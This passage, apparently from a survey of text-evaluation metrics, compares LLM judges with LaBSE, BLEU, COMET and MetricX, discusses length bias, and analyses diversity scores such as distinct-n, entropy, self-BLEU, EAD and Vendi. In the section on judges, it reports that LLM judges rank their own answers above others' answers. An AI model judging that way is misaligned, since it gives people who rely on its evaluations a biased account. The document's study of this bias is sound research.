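| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Language models used as judges agree best with human ratings overall, with averages of up to about 0.56, compared with 0.35 for LaBSE, but they all have difficulty judging style. Two of the strongest commercial models judge style only slightly better than edit distance does, and much worse than Gemma 4 31B, an open model.

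Jangra and de Wynter argue that these correlations understate the simple metrics. Their alternative is to convert each metric's scores to the human scale and train a regression model to predict the human rating. They then measure the average error on texts that the model has not seen:

Ψ = (E₀ − E_metric)/(E₀ − E_human)

E₀ is the error from always guessing the average rating, and E_human is the error from using one annotator to predict the other two. If these are 1.0 and 0.4, a metric with an error of 0.7, halfway between them, gets a Ψ of 0.5.

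By this measure, LaBSE and a count of copied text tie for the best single-metric result on style, at 0.43, ahead of every judge. LaBSE had looked useless because its correlation with style, positive in most languages but strongly negative in Frisian and Japanese, averaged near zero. A model fitted separately for each language can correct for the change in sign, but unlike a judge, it needs human ratings in every language.

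No metric did well across all the languages and dimensions. English had the lowest scores, so the amount of training text in a language does not explain the differences. Some of the variation comes from Ψ itself, which tends to be higher where annotators disagree more, because a less consistent human standard is easier to match. On usability in Japanese, it exceeded 1 because one annotator often disagreed with the other two. Ψ is therefore less comparable between languages than Jangra and de Wynter intended. Their comparison also leaves out BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET.

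### Unfamiliar texts and the Galen translations

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) found that metrics trained on ratings lost much more of their agreement with people on biomedical translations than overlap metrics or untrained embedding metrics did. This contradicts what organizers of the WMT metrics competition wrote in 2022, that trained metrics were robust to different domains.

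Ancient Greek medicine is even further from the usual training data. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had three commercial language models translate 20 passages by the physician Galen, half from a work of theory and half from a book of drug recipes. Specialists marked the errors in all 60 translations and scored each one out of 100, without knowing which model had written it.

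| Metric | Pearson, all 60 | Spearman, all 60 | Pearson, theory (30) | Pearson, recipes (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| COMET | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| BLEU | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| BLEURT | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

BLEURT, which is trained to predict human ratings, agrees with the specialists less than BLEU does. BERTScore also agrees with them more than COMET does, but this result is less certain because it depends on a few very bad translations. By rank correlation, COMET is slightly ahead of BERTScore.

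None of the metrics could separate the good translations from one another. The theory translations averaged 95.2 with a standard deviation of 4.8, while the recipes had a standard deviation of 26.2. This narrower range alone would reduce BERTScore's correlation from 0.85 to about 0.28. The observed correlation was −0.10, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.27, so the narrow range explains much of the drop but perhaps not all of it.

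COMET also scored the worst passages almost as high as the rest. On the two worst recipe passages, the human scores were 56.7 points lower than on the other recipes, but COMET's were only 4.8 points lower. ChatGPT's version of one had 13 critical errors and a human score of 0, but COMET gave it 73.3%, close to its average of 76.3% for the recipes. Gemini's version of the other scored 25.2 with the specialists and 75.6% with COMET, which is higher than ChatGPT's average COMET score for the whole book. A user who discarded everything below some fixed COMET score could easily have kept this version.

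### Length

A trained metric can also learn an unintended bias from its ratings, such as a bias against longer texts. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined one to five consecutive segments of professionally corrected translations, which they treat as free of errors, into passages. The score should stay the same as the passages get longer, but all six reference-free metrics tested gave five-segment passages lower scores than single segments in all ten languages.

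| Metric | Drop from one segment to five (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0–8.0 |
| CometKiwi, a reference-free COMET | 1.5–5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0, trained as a judge | 1.7–5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 1.8–8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 2.5–9.3 |
| Qwen3 8B as judge | 5.4–13.5 |

A minor error is worth 4 points on this scale, so MetricX-24 in effect scored a perfect passage as if it had one or two minor errors. Some caution about long texts is reasonable, because each extra sentence could contain a mistake. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that MetricX's training data contained very few long texts without errors, so the model had learned to treat length itself as evidence of errors. Larger versions of MetricX favored short translations at least as much as smaller ones. Training the model to predict errors per token instead of total errors reduced the penalty on long passages,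 as did giving it a reference.

They also compared a longer and a shorter translation of the same source, in 1,759 pairs that two professionals had judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter one higher half the time. MetricX-24 did so in 56.4% of cases for translations out of English and 51.9% for translations into English, and CometKiwi did so in 50.4% and 60.4%. Chance could move each figure by about three points, so only MetricX-24's result out of English and CometKiwi's result into English are clear evidence of bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the shorter text less than half the time, in 40.6% and 42.2% of cases. Replacing a trained metric with a language model judge may therefore reverse the length bias instead of removing it.

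### Judges that prefer their own output

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists studies in which the order, length and emotional tone of the answers also influenced LLM judges' decisions. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own writing, is the most troublesome bias for anyone comparing language models.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other models give that same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the models' names would do little to help.

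Another possible explanation for self-preference is that judges favor familiar wording. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing a judge's own outputs with others that it found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable texts, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. Judges can also be biased against their own outputs, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026).

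A judge model can agree well with people and still favor its own answers. In the statistics study, DeepSeek's grades correlated more strongly with the human grades on its own answers (0.37) than on any other model's. But a judge could rank its own answers correctly and still give each one an extra point, which wouldn't change the correlation within those answers.

### When a fixed formula is the better choice

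Judges are much cheaper than human annotators. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* reports that judge scoring in one stage of its study cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation. BLEU costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time under the same settings. A trained metric with public weights, such as MetricX-24, is also repeatable but needs much more computing power. Results from a commercial judge are the hardest to reproduce, because its answers can vary between runs and the provider may change or withdraw the model. Small open judges avoid that problem but can be unreliable in other ways. In the length study, Llama 3.1 8B gave usable output for both translations in only 731 of the 1,759 pairs.

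Developers can also train their systems to score well on a particular metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that some entrants had optimized for the same metrics that the organizers used to rank them. The organizers combined several trained metrics and language-model judges to reduce the effect of this, but these often agree with one another. The organizers still consider human evaluation indispensable.

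For most questions about relevance or reasoning, the extra accuracy of a judge or a well-matched trained metric is worth the cost. A fixed formula is still better in a few cases:

- The question is about wording. To find out whether a rewrite copied too much, or whether a software update changed a system's output, counting shared text answers it directly.
- Good answers have to use particular words, as in the German law exams.
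- The developer has human ratings for calibration and a very large number of texts to score. In Jangra and de Wynter's study, calibrated simple metrics came close to the best judges on factual accuracy and leakage.
- The results have to be comparable with older ones, or someone else has to be able to reproduce them exactly years later.

A formula-based metric such as BLEU is also a useful safeguard alongside a trained metric. BLEU always gives an empty translation its worst score, zero, but one version of MetricX-24 did not reliably penalize empty translations.

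### Combining metrics into one predictor

If metrics measure different things, combining them should predict human ratings better than using any one alone. Jangra and de Wynter found this for style: all their metrics combined reached a Ψ of 0.78, compared with 0.43 for the best single metric. Combining metrics added little for factual accuracy and leakage, where one metric usually provided most of the information. Jangra and de Wynter had roughly 800 tasks per language to train on, which few developers could match.

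AutoMetrics, which Ryan and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is meant for developers with fewer than 100 ratings. A language model first writes 17 new judges for the task, most of them covering a single criterion or rubric. The program then selects the most suitable candidates from these and a bank of 48 published metrics. Finally, it combines them by partial least squares, a regression method for cases with many overlapping predictors and little data. With the metrics' standardized scores in a table X and the human ratings in y, the method looks for the weights w, with a total length of 1, that maximize

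cov(Xw, y)²

Each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. If three metrics correlate at 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. This method is crude, because two nearly identical metrics both get full weight, but it cannot overfit much. The program keeps the metrics with the largest weights and refits the model.

The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings on three of the five tasks, with 95% intervals over five runs. MetaMetrics is an earlier method that fits a more flexible model to a fixed set of existing metrics.

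| Method | Product descriptions | Chatbot helpfulness | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| MetaMetrics | −0.21 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.00 | −0.12 ± 0.02 |
| Single judge, GPT-4o mini | 0.16 ± 0.14 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.13 |
| AutoMetrics, GPT-4o mini | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
| Single judge, Qwen3 32B | 0.27 ± 0.13 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.19 |
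| AutoMetrics, Qwen3 32B | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.37 ± 0.08 |

The gain is largest for product descriptions, a task that none of the published metrics was designed for. On chatbot replies, where suitable metrics already existed, AutoMetrics is about level with the best of them. Ryan and colleagues' claim that it beats every baseline on all five tasks holds only with Qwen3. With GPT-4o mini, its scores for travel plans had no relationship with the human ratings, and a single judge did better. That dataset has only 72 plans. A developer with so few ratings would need to hold some out to test whether the combination works.

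## What distinct-n, entropy and self-BLEU each count

The metrics described so far score one text at a time, while distinct-n, entropy and self-BLEU measure the variety of a whole set of texts. All three also change with the amount of text, so two sets may score differently even if they are equally varied.

### Distinct-n

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 to measure a common fault in the chatbots of the time. On film dialogue, a standard neural model gave one of four stock replies, such as "I don't know" or "Oh my god", 32% of the time. The score is low for a system like this:

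distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set / total number of n-grams in the set

The three invented replies "I don't know", "I don't know" and "I love this song" contain ten words, six of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.60. They also contain seven pairs of adjacent words, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 5/7, or 0.71. Li and colleagues divided by the number of words for both distinct-1 and distinct-2, which would make distinct-2 0.50 here. The choice matters most for short replies. A three-word reply has two word pairs, so dividing by words limits its distinct-2 to 0.67.

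### Entropy

Distinct-n ignores how often each n-gram occurs. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives the example of 100 words that are all either A or B. Distinct-1 is 0.02 whether each occurs 50 times or A occurs once and B 99 times. The paper therefore proposed a score based on entropy:

entropy = −Σ r log r

Here r is an n-gram's share of all the n-grams in the set, and the sum runs over the different n-grams. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The even mixture of A and B has an entropy of 1 bit, and the uneven one has 0.08 bits. A set with an entropy of H bits is as varied as one with 2^H equally common n-grams.

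Distinct-1 and entropy can disagree even when two sets have the same length:

| Set of 100 words | Distinct-1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One word 50 times, 50 other words once each | 0.51 | 3.82 bits |
| 50 words twice each | 0.50 | 5.64 bits |

The set in which one word makes up half the text has a slightly higher distinct-1 because it contains one more distinct word. Its entropy is lower, equal to that of 14 equally common words, compared with 50 for the other set.

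Papers don't always state the base of the logarithm. The 2018 paper gives an entropy of 9.57 for the four-word runs in 2,000 human replies from Reddit. With base-2 logarithms, that would correspond to about 760 equally common runs, which is implausibly few for so many replies. With natural logarithms it corresponds to about 14,000, so the paper almost certainly used those. The paper also describes the score as one for "a given sentence", but the longest sentence in the data has 53 words and could not score above 3.9 with natural logarithms, so the published figures must come from all the replies together. Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020) state in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* that they calculate entropy over 50,000 texts.

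"Entropy" can also mean the spread of the probabilities that a model assigns to whole texts, as it does in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019). A user can't calculate this kind of entropy from the texts alone.

### Self-BLEU

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned BLEU into a diversity score by comparing generated texts with one another. Each of the m texts in turn is the candidate, and all the others serve as its references:

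self-BLEU = (1/m) × Σᵢ BLEU(text i, all the other texts)

Unlike distinct-n and entropy, self-BLEU is higher when texts are less diverse. It also measures only overlap between texts. If one text repeats a sentence ten times and no other text contains it, distinct-n and entropy fall, but self-BLEU needn't rise.

Metrics that pool n-grams across texts, such as distinct-n, can miss a long phrase that many of the texts share. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) examined models trained on human preferences and found that continuations of the same prompt could contain many different n-grams and still share long passages. On average, the most common runs of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the continuations. If 60 of 100 texts, each 200 words long, share one ten-word phrase and nothing else, the set contains 19,100 ten-word runs, of which 59 are repeats, so distinct-10 falls only from 1 to 0.997. A person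 reading a few of the texts would probably notice the phrase.

### One prompt or the whole corpus

All three scores need a set of texts. Researchers either pool the outputs for many prompts, or generate several outputs for each prompt, score each group and average the results.

Suppose two systems each answer three prompts three times. System A has a different answer for each prompt and repeats it word for word. System B gives three different answers to each prompt, but uses the same three for every prompt. Each answer has four words, and no two different answers share a word.

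| | Distinct-1 | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, all nine answers pooled | 0.33 | 3.58 bits | 1 |
| System A, average per prompt | 0.33 | 2.00 bits | 1 |
| System B, average per prompt | 1.00 | 3.58 bits | 0 |

Pooling the outputs gives the systems identical scores, because each has produced three different answers, each three times. Scoring each prompt separately fully distinguishes the systems, but it gives the better score to the one whose answers don't depend on the question.

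Li and colleagues pooled one reply per message over a whole test set. This suits their purpose because a chatbot that says "I don't know" to everyone will score badly. But replies pooled this way can't show whether a user who asks the same question again will get anything new, which is the usual concern with current language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, define diversity over outputs for the same prompt. They give the example of asking for a summer destination in the United States, where a chat model tends to keep naming the same place. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, also define diversity this way, and they generate 16 outputs for each prompt and average over the prompts.

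### How length changes distinct-n and entropy

Li and colleagues divided by the number of words "to avoid favoring long sentences", but this overcorrects and favors short ones. As a text gets longer, it repeats more words, so the total grows faster than the number of different words. Researchers studying children's speech had found decades earlier that this ratio fell as a child talked more.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a program draws C words at random from a vocabulary of V, with every word equally likely. The chance that it never draws a particular word is ((V − 1)/V)^C. The expected number of different words is therefore

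E = V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C)

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words:

| Words drawn | Expected different words | Distinct-1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 6.55 bits |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 | 9.14 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 9.89 bits |

Every row draws its words from the same source, but as the text gets longer, distinct-1 falls toward zero while entropy rises toward its maximum of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. A system that simply writes more will therefore tend to look less diverse by distinct-1 and more diverse by entropy.

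Longer passages of real text can also score lower. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds the distinct-1 through distinct-4 scores, for a maximum of 4. A sample of news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while their first three sentences scored 3.04.

Length is a particular problem when comparing language models before and after training on instructions or human preferences, because that training tends to make answers longer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) warns that n-gram scores can penalize the trained models for length alone. The bias can also make a new method look better than it is. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a model to reason more briefly and reported a rise in distinct-n as a gain in diversity, but shorter output would probably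 have raised distinct-n anyway. The paper also found a rise in a length-adjusted version of the score, which is better evidence of a gain.

### Expectation-adjusted distinct

That version comes from Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. They divide the number of different words, N, by the number expected from random drawing instead of by the total:

EAD = N/E = N / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C))

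In the example with 1,000 words, the expected EAD is 1 in every row, so the length effect disappears.

Liu and colleagues tested EAD on ten dialogue systems and two datasets. On everyday conversations from the DailyDialog collection, two of the systems, UL and CP, both had a distinct-1 of 2.35%. But UL's replies were longer and, judging from the published averages, contained about 1,350 different words, compared with about 1,180 in CP's. UL scored higher than CP both on EAD (5.23% to 4.80%) and with human raters (5.35 to 5.08 out of 10).

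The human ratings come from crowdworkers who compared groups of 15 replies from each system, with 100 groups per system and at least three workers per group. The table gives the correlations between the scores and these ratings across the ten systems.

| Correlation | DailyDialog, distinct-1 | DailyDialog, EAD | Film subtitles, distinct-1 | Film subtitles, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
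| Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

EAD has the higher correlation in all six comparisons, but ten systems are too few to be strong evidence. On DailyDialog, the difference between the Pearson correlations is not significant (the Williams test gives a t of about 0.9, and significance requires about 1.9). AdaLab also scored far higher than the other systems on both metrics and in the human ratings. Without it, the Pearson correlations fall to 0.34 for distinct-1 and 0.40 for EAD.

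The instructions also favored EAD. Raters were told not to count different words, because adding a new word gets harder as a sentence gets longer. EAD is based on the same reasoning, so its better agreement with the ratings may partly reflect the instructions.

EAD also removes the length effect completely only if the system draws evenly from all V words, which no real system does. Liu and colleagues recommend setting V to BERT's vocabulary size, 30,522. With that value, if the program above draws from only 1,000 words, its EAD for the three lengths is 0.95, 0.64 and 0.12, almost the same as its distinct-1.

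The amount of text matters as well:

- With little text, E is close to the total number of words, so EAD is close to distinct-1. For 16 outputs of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the two differ by less than 1%.
- With a lot of text, E is close to V, so EAD becomes little more than a count of different words, and longer output can raise it. In the DailyDialog test, the total number of words ranged from about 48,000 to 66,000 across the systems, but E ranged only from about 24,000 to 27,000.

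EAD therefore does little to correct for length when researchers calculate it separately for each prompt, unless the outputs are long. Karouzos and colleagues calculate it this way, and report that on story prompts EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after one model was trained further, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the trained model's outputs mean much the same thing in varied words. That may be right, but a change in story length could account for part of the rise in EAD.

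Raising V from 30,522 to 100,000 would lower EAD from 5.1% to 3.1% for one of Liu and colleagues' own systems, although they write that the choice of V makes little difference above about 30,000. Using the same V for longer n-grams can also push EAD above 1, because there are far more possible five-word runs than words. A set of 100,000 different runs would get an EAD of 1.58 with a V of 100,000. Karouzos and colleagues, who average over runs of one to five tokens, cap the result at 1.

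Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed stable across text lengths on several datasets but decreased for longer posts on Twitter. They suggest that the platform's length limit leads people to say more in fewer words. They advise checking how EAD varies with length in the training data before using it.

### How the settings change self-BLEU

Self-BLEU rises with the number of texts, because each additional text is another reference that might contain a matching n-gram. Suppose a four-word run from one text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any other given text. The chance that at least one other text contains it is 0.9% in a set of 10 texts, 63% in a set of 1,000 and almost 100% in a set of 10,000. Longer texts also raise self-BLEU, since each contains more runs that could match. If longer texts double the chance per text to 2 in 1,000, the chance of a match among 100 other texts rises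 from 9.5% to 18%.

*Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the paper that introduced self-BLEU doesn't report how many texts it used. The 2019 paper scored each of 1,000 sentences against the other 999, while Nadeem and colleagues used 10,000 texts.

The maximum n-gram length can change the ranking of systems. The table shows three of the early text generators that Zhu and colleagues trained on image captions. TextGAN and SeqGAN learn partly from a second network trained to distinguish their output from real text.

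| Longest n-gram counted | TextGAN | SeqGAN | Ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.942 | 0.950 | 0.916 |
| 3 words | 0.931 | 0.840 | 0.769 |
| 4 words | 0.804 | 0.670 | 0.583 |
| 5 words | 0.746 | 0.489 | 0.408 |

Counting runs of up to two words makes TextGAN look slightly more diverse than SeqGAN. Counting longer runs makes it look much less diverse.

Results from different papers are hard to compare even with the same n. Montahaei and colleagues retrained the ordinary language model with the Texygen software on captions from the same collection, and its self-BLEU with runs of up to four words was 0.425 instead of 0.583. They used more training captions and a different rule for when to stop training, and they may also have scored a different number of texts.

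Some researchers use the name self-BLEU for a different quantity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes it as a comparison of texts in pairs, with one text as the only reference for the other. Two summaries of different news stories rarely share a four-word run, so most pairs score zero or close to it, depending on how the software smooths zero counts. The averages for six language models on one news dataset ranged only from 0 to 0.047. The paper found a low correlation between this score and text length, but that is weak evidence about the original version, in which every text has many references.

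Published formulas for self-BLEU can also be misleading if taken literally. Nadeem and colleagues write it as the BLEU score of the set against itself, which would make each text one of its own references, so it would always score 1. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives a formula that explicitly leaves each text out of its own references.

Self-BLEU is also slow, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that scores of this kind would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 instructions. Researchers with large sets therefore have to use a sample, and its size affects the result.

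### Why random words look perfectly diverse

Text can score well on all three metrics without making sense. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, point out that a model producing random words gets a perfect self-BLEU. If 1,000 texts each contain 20 words drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 30,000, any two texts will almost certainly share no four-word run, so self-BLEU is 0. Almost no pair of adjacent words occurs twice, so distinct-2 is about 1. Entropy is close to the highest possible for that amount of text. EAD is also about 1, because its denominator is the number of different words that random drawing would produce.

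Real systems can benefit from the same effect to a lesser degree. In Montahaei and colleagues' test, the ordinary language model had a self-BLEU of 0.425, compared with 0.489 for human-written captions, so the model's captions scored as more diverse. Its mistakes may have helped, since an odd combination of words is unlikely to appear in its other captions. (Zhu and colleagues report that all their models were less diverse than the human captions, but they don't give a figure for those captions.) Li and colleagues also found that an older translation-based chatbot had a higher distinct-2 than their best new system, 0.351 to 0.270, although people preferred the new system's replies.

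To address this, Montahaei and colleagues propose MS-Jaccard, which compares the generated n-grams with those in real text. It calculates how often each n-gram occurs per sentence, on average, in the generated set and in a real set. It then adds up the smaller of the two values for each n-gram and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Repetition and nonsense both lower the score. With n-grams of up to four words, the human captions scored 0.430 and the language model 0.322. Nadeem and colleagues instead report diversity alongside a separate quality score, and compare the quality of different methods at the same level of diversity.

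### What to hold fixed and report

Length is the hardest thing to hold constant, and researchers have tried several ways:

- Cutting the texts. *RLCD* (2023) took 10,000 words from each system and no more than the first 20 words of any reply. This is simple, but it misses repetition later in a long text. If researchers cut everything to the shortest output, they may also have to recalculate all the scores when they add a new system.
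- Selecting or producing texts of similar length. Nadeem and colleagues kept only texts of 40 to 50 tokens. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) added a penalty during training to keep the average length close to that of the original model.
- Comparing each text with others of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) used 800,000 generated stories to work out how diverse a story with a given number of words usually is, then ranked new stories against that standard.

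For a fair comparison, two systems also need the same prompts, the same number of outputs per prompt and the same way of splitting text into words or tokens. Sampling settings matter because a higher temperature makes a model's word choices more random. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended value for the original model was 1.0. This keeps the comparison controlled, but the results may understate how varied that model would be in normal use.

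A paper that uses these metrics should report the average length of each system's output and whether it pooled the outputs or averaged over prompts. For distinct-n, it should also report n and the denominator, and for EAD the vocabulary size. For entropy, it should report n and the base of the logarithm. For self-BLEU, it should report the number of texts, the longest n-gram, the smoothing method and whether each text had one reference or many. Scoring human answers to the same prompts in the same way also helps, because developers rarely want the highest possible diversity.

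## Whether diversity scores agree with one another and with people

Distinct-n, entropy and self-BLEU count word sequences, so they detect a difference in meaning only when the wording also differs. Most people who want varied output care more about meaning than wording. Researchers have therefore tested how well these scores measure variety of meaning, using human writers, human raters and, more recently, language models in place of human raters.

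### New wording and new answers

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, show two sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" Here are three replies from each:

| One answer in new words | Different answers |
|---|---|
| Not much. | Pretty much everything. |
| Very little, it was uneventful. | Nothing, really. |
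| Blah, you didn't miss anything. | Why do you even care? |

Both columns have form diversity, but only the right-hand one has content diversity. No word occurs twice in either column, so distinct-1 is 1 and self-BLEU is 0 for both. Entropy wrongly ranks the left-hand column as more diverse (3.58 bits against 3.32) because its replies contain two more words in total.

Answers that differ in meaning almost always differ in wording, so a score that counts words will often track variety of meaning to some extent. The match is only partial because the same answer is easy to reword.

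### Two tests of the scores

Tevet and Berant tested the scores on three tasks: writing an ending for a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt. For the content test, crowdworkers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible, then picked one of their own and rephrased it five times. This produced 100 sets with varied content and 100 with uniform content per task. For the decoding test, language models generated sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2.

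The table gives the Spearman correlation of each score with the type of set (content test) or the temperature (decoding test). The Sentence-BERT model turns a whole sentence into one vector. To get a diversity score from it or from BERTScore, Tevet and Berant averaged the similarity over all pairs of responses in a set and reversed the sign. The human score is the average of ten crowdworkers' ratings of the whole set.

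| Score | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: prompts | Decoding: stories | Decoding: replies | Decoding: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Of the scores in the table, distinct-n correlates best with temperature and worst with content. The temperature and content correlations aren't directly comparable, because the content test has only two classes. Even a score that separated them perfectly would reach a correlation of about 0.87, unless it gave many sets the same value. The human result of 0.85 for stories is therefore close to the maximum. With the best possible cutoff, the human ratings classify 95% of the story sets correctly, compared with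 90% for Sentence-BERT and 77% for distinct-n.

Tevet and Berant conclude that people judge content diversity much better than any automatic score. This holds for stories and prompts, but for replies the human ratings classified 81% of the sets correctly and Sentence-BERT 79%, a difference of about four sets in 200.

Tevet and Berant also compared ways of questioning raters. Rating a whole set worked better than rating the similarity of each pair (0.81 against 0.74 in the decoding test for replies) and cost a third as much. Asking specifically about content gave about the same results as asking about diversity in general. When they asked only about form, the ratings still correlated with content at 0.35 to 0.56, either because raters had trouble separating form from content or because sets with more varied content also varied more in form.

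The content test did not include entropy or self-BLEU, but a similar score that compares the n-grams of each pair of responses did about as well as distinct-n.

An entailment model can also measure diversity of meaning, by checking whether replies imply or contradict one another. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) compared scores of this kind with Tevet and Berant's human ratings. One version correlated with the ratings at 0.64 on the content test and 0.41 on the decoding test, whereas distinct-n correlated more strongly on the decoding test.

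### The McDiv benchmark

Tevet and Berant then collected about 6,000 sets in the same way as for the content test and released them as a benchmark called McDiv. It includes a harder subset of about 3,000 sets, McDiv nuggets, which they chose so that distinct-n had no correlation with content diversity. On the replies in this subset, the correlation with content diversity was 0.7 for human ratings and 0.6 for Sentence-BERT.

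*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) tests a new score on McDiv and lists the older ones for comparison. On the full benchmark, Sentence-BERT is still ahead, classifying 83% to 90% of the sets correctly, against about 74% for distinct-n. On the nuggets subset, distinct-n performs at chance, but this is not new evidence about distinct-n, because Tevet and Berant selected the subset to produce that result.

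The way the workers wrote the uniform sets may also distort some comparisons. Khoriaty and colleagues found that many of these sets paraphrase one specific, dramatic ending, which is harder for a language model to predict than a typical response. A diversity score based on predictability could be high for a uniform set because its one idea is unusual.

### What temperature changes

Temperature raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two words, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.94 and 0.06 when T is 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 when T is 2.

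Tevet and Berant conclude from the decoding test that temperature mostly affects form, because distinct-n follows temperature more closely than human ratings do. This is plausible but indirect. Human ratings are noisier than word counts, which lowers their correlation with anything, and their correlation with temperature was still 0.69 to 0.81.

In one of the paper's own examples, raising the temperature also changes the meaning. The story is about a man who calls the authorities because the house next door is on fire. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five endings are "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings differ in content, though some of it makes no sense. The fire department arrives in one, and the fire "turned out to be a mechanic" in another.

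In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), three people compared pairs of datasets generated at different temperatures, and their ranking agreed strongly with the temperatures. This confirms that readers notice the difference, but they could have been responding to wording, meaning or both. The evidence supports the claim that temperature changes wording more reliably than it changes meaning, which is weaker than Tevet and Berant's claim. Tevet and Berant also used models from 2019, GPT-2 and MASS, and newer ones may respond differently.

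### The Vendi score

Averaging similarity over pairs, as Tevet and Berant did, gives a number with no natural unit. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. The program fills a table with the similarity of every pair of texts, divides it by the number of texts and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

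Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Unrelated texts (s = 0) score 2 and identical ones (s = 1) score 1. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38.

The kind of diversity the Vendi Score measures depends on how similarity is computed. With n-gram overlap it measures diversity of form, and with sentence embeddings it measures diversity of content, though errors in the embeddings also affect the score. A later version adds a parameter q, and a low value such as 0.5 gives more weight to rare items.

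### Commonsense sentences rated by GPT-4o

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested 12 diversity scores, including the three usual ones. In the main task, a model gets a few words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and writes sentences that use all of them sensibly. The sentences were grouped in sets of four. Some sets contained paraphrases, which lower content diversity, and others contained nonsense or sentences with shuffled words.

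Zhang, Peng and Bollegala had the language model GPT-4o rate the diversity of each set of sentences from 1 to 5, and averaged five ratings. They then compared pairs of sets of the same quality and measured how often each score matched GPT-4o's ratings on which set was more diverse. The table gives these percentages for sentences by three language models, where 50% is chance.

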